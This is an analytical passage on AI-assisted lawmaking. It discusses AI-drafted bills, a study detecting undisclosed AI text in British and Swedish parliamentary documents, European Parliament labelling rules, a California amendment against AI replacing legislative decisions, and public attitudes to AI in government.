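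Most drafts never come to a vote, and those that do have usually passed through several people who could change them, so none of this means that Congress has enacted laws it did not authorize. The danger is that lawyers who spend their day correcting citations will have less time to ask whether a member really wanted a deduction. State legislatures still have lawyers and editors who check AI-assisted bills, as the head of South Dakota's legislative research council told The Economist (2026), but they too are overworked.

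AI can also help legislators understand what they are voting on. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, told The Economist that she uses it to check lobbyists' claims during hearings and has caught some of them lying. Schneier and Sanders would rather a legislator write bills with a trustworthy AI that only the legislator controls than with a company's lobbyist. This seems right if the legislator really does control the AI. When outside groups send Congress drafts written by chatbots, the lobbyists are the ones using the AI.

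House Republicans built a more specialized tool, the "Byrd Bot". In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group, announced a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with the bot, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The name refers to a Senate rule that lets certain bills pass by a simple majority if every provision affects the budget. The bot searches documents and writes provisions meant to satisfy the rule. The use of AI was public before any vote, and the members who commissioned the bot had a clear political aim. If the bot misapplied the rule, the mistake would come to light in the Senate, which is a better check than most AI drafts get.

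### Unlabeled text in London and Stockholm

Politicians who disclose using AI are probably a small share of those who use it. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed use in the parliaments of the United Kingdom and Sweden.

The researchers began with 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT existed. A language model summarized each one, and models then wrote new texts from the summaries, much as a politician might use one to expand a few notes. The researchers trained a simple program on both sets. It weights each word and pair of words by whether they are more typical of the human texts or the AI ones, then adds up the weights. When tested on paragraphs not used in training, it was right 95 percent of the time in English and 97 percent in Swedish. Anyone can inspect the weights, which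 is important when the result might damage somebody's reputation.

The researchers then ran the program on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts published between 2021 and April 2026.

| Share of texts that the program flagged | First period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| UK, the text as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |
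| Sweden, the text as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |

Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported the study's finding as AI-written text in up to 15 percent of parliamentary speeches. But the study excluded speeches, because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that would have distorted the program's results. The 15 percent figure also applies only to the UK in the first four months of 2026, and it includes texts with as little as one paragraph suspected of being AI-written.

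Some of those are false alarms. The program flagged 2.4 percent of British texts in 2021, when hardly any politician could have used such a model. An error rate of 0.2 percent per paragraph would produce about that many false alarms in texts of a dozen paragraphs. More worryingly, the share flagged had already risen to 3.5 percent in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. As political language changes, a program trained on texts from before 2021 may flag new human phrases as AI-written. Britain's change of government in 2024 may also have affected the share. But these changes are unlikely to explain most of the sixfold rise, and the program may miss AI text that a person has edited. The Swedish figures for whole texts are perhaps the strongest evidence, because they started near zero and rose every year.

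Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude", checked each match by hand, and found that nobody had disclosed using AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises its members to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, but its guidelines are not binding.

The two kinds of text also matter differently for authorization. British written statements are mostly announcements by ministers. Parliament does not vote on them, and the minister who signs one is responsible for it regardless of who or what wrote it. Swedish motions are proposals from members, and the Riksdag votes on them, so an unlabeled motion is closer to what happened in Porto Alegre. The program cannot show who chose the policy in either country, because a member who dictated every point to a chatbot and one who asked it for an idea could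 produce texts that look the same.

### Labels in Brussels and a ban in California

Since 2024, European Parliament staff have had to label work they did with AI. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that members do not have to label amendments, questions or speeches they prepared with AI. If the aim is to inform those who vote, the rule applies to the wrong people, because members put their names to amendments and their colleagues rely on them when they vote.

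European Parliament officials worry about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. The parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received legal advice from an AI tool that the parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove wrong. In November 2026 the parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told members that they remained responsible for every decision and that people should know when AI had played a part, so that voters can hold lawmakers to account.

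Chiocchetti promised new guidelines soon, under which people should be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check all work before it leaves the office. Making them binding on members may require a change to the parliament's rules of procedure, which would have to go through its constitutional affairs committee. The two groups differ because the administration can instruct its staff but not elected members, who do not work for it, though this does not justify the difference.

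If most members come to use AI, a label that said only "made with AI" would soon be of little use, because it would appear on nearly every text, including those where AI only corrected the spelling. Porto Alegre's file is more informative because it shows what the sponsor asked for and what the AI added. A member who read it would know to ask about the 30 days. Legislatures could require sponsors of bills and amendments to disclose their instructions to the AI, list the provisions that came from it, and state that they have read the text and will defend it. This would depend on members telling the truth, and some might not, because they might fear, as Rosário did, that their colleagues would reject a labeled bill. A rule would at least attach consequences to concealment.

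Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, chose December 7, 2026 to introduce an amendment to the state constitution that would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in making laws, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, and the amendment would not ban AI from drafting altogether, despite the headline. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decisions in its creation. The amendment needs approval from two-thirds of both houses and then a majority of voters.

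Krell and Slater have similar aims, since both want people to make the important decisions. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that people had not made them, and the law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule must specify precisely who may not use what. Porto Alegre's law would be a hard case because a human chose its purpose and 36 councillors could have rejected it, but AI set the deadline and the penalty. A court would have to ask how much each councillor had thought about the bill to decide whether AI had "replaced" their judgment, and many laws written by people would fail that test.

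Invalidating the law is also a severe remedy. Suppose a tenant has relied on a new limit on rent increases for three years when the landlord discovers that a chatbot wrote the clause. The landlord would have a strong incentive to sue, even though the legislature had debated the limit and voted for it. It would be fairer to penalize the legislator who hid the chatbot's role and let the legislature vote on the clause again.

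The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose earlier work defended algorithms in government agencies, shares some of Krell's concern. He thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, but he warned that legislators who rely on it too much may stop thinking problems through and "start to abdicate". Calo adds that legislators might never learn to write laws. Both warnings are about habits that form over years, so a rule that applies to one law at a time is not well suited to preventing those habits.

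### Where no elected body votes on the text

Government agencies write far more rules than legislatures do. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before an official signs the final version. Courts can strike down a poorly reasoned rule, and Congress can cancel one. But if Congress does nothing, the rule takes effect without any elected body having voted on its text.

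The public's authorization of such a rule therefore comes from an earlier statute and from the official who signs. AI drafting makes both more important. In Porto Alegre, 36 people could each have noticed a strange clause, whereas a department may have only a few specialists who know the subject, and they will spend less time on each rule if they use AI to save time. Public comments help if people at the agency read them. If the agency used the same model to write the rule, summarize the objections and draft the replies, the model would have done most of the reading and writing before the official signed.

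Agencies also use AI to apply rules. Schneier and Sanders describe a program that the US agency in charge of Medicare introduced in December 2025. It pays companies that use AI to reject requests for treatment the agency considers wasteful. They point out that the same technology could speed up approvals. Officials chose to use it for rejections when they decided what to pay for, so a patient who objects to that use has a complaint against them more than against the software.

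The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for AI-assisted lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Two months later it announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Formally, both roles are advisory, since human rulers still issue the laws.

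The rulers of the United Arab Emirates appoint half of the 40 members of its Federal National Council, and an electorate that the rulers select chooses the rest. The council can discuss bills and recommend changes but cannot block them. Citizens did not have the power to decide on laws before, so the AI has not taken it from them. A draft written by AI can gain democratic authorization only if the body that adopts it is itself democratically authorized. The Emirati plan might produce clearer and more consistent laws, but its success would not show what an elected parliament can safely delegate.

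Faster drafting mostly saves officials' time where a few people decide, but in a parliament, opponents use some of the time between a draft and a vote to read the bill, lobby groups to object and newspapers to explain it. France took a more cautious approach. Its government has an AI model that helps to deal with the many amendments parliament considers, and members still vote on them.

### What the public accepts

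In a 2021 IE University survey, 51 percent of Europeans supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. The survey took place more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

More recent evidence is less favorable. Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara in which nearly half of British respondents did not support members of parliament using even AI assistants. This shows that AI advice can meet wide resistance even when members keep the power to decide. It does not show that opinion has moved against AI, because only 31 percent of British respondents favored replacing politicians in 2021, and the two surveys asked about different things.

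In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. Coglianese summed up the reaction as "We elected a president, not an algorithm". Lee had made the decision himself, so the objection is hard to understand as a complaint about delegation. Perhaps people thought he was using the machine's supposed neutrality to avoid defending his own view.

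Experiments can separate advising from deciding better than such incidents do. In a 2020 study, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked people in Germany to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Politicians alone scored best on giving citizens a say. Respondents rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians decided with an AI system as when they decided alone. They judged decisions by an AI alone the least legitimate. Few respondents had used the kinds of systems they were asked to imagine, and today's systems might change their minds in either direction. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between a drafter and a decision-maker quite well.

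Such studies measure acceptance, though they call it legitimacy. Acceptance still matters for practical reasons. If residents distrust AI, a council that lets an AI set charges can expect more appeals and unpaid bills. Surveys might also help with a question Slater leaves open, which is what decisions are important enough for a community to keep. If most people would let an AI set bus timetables but not prison sentences, that is some evidence about which decisions they regard as part of governing themselves. They could still be wrong, for instance if the timetable cut off the poorest district without most people noticing.

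Voting hands over power, unlike answering a survey. Lechterman mentions two chatbots that developers created as politicians, SAM in New Zealand and Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018. If 51 percent of voters had elected one of them in a fair election, they would have given it limited power for a fixed term and had to live with the result.

Opposition in a survey has the same limits. If Porto Alegre's residents had disliked a law written by ChatGPT, that would not have undone the council's vote. It would have given councillors a reason to repeal the law or, more sensibly, to ask whether residents objected to the waiver, the use of ChatGPT or the secrecy about it.
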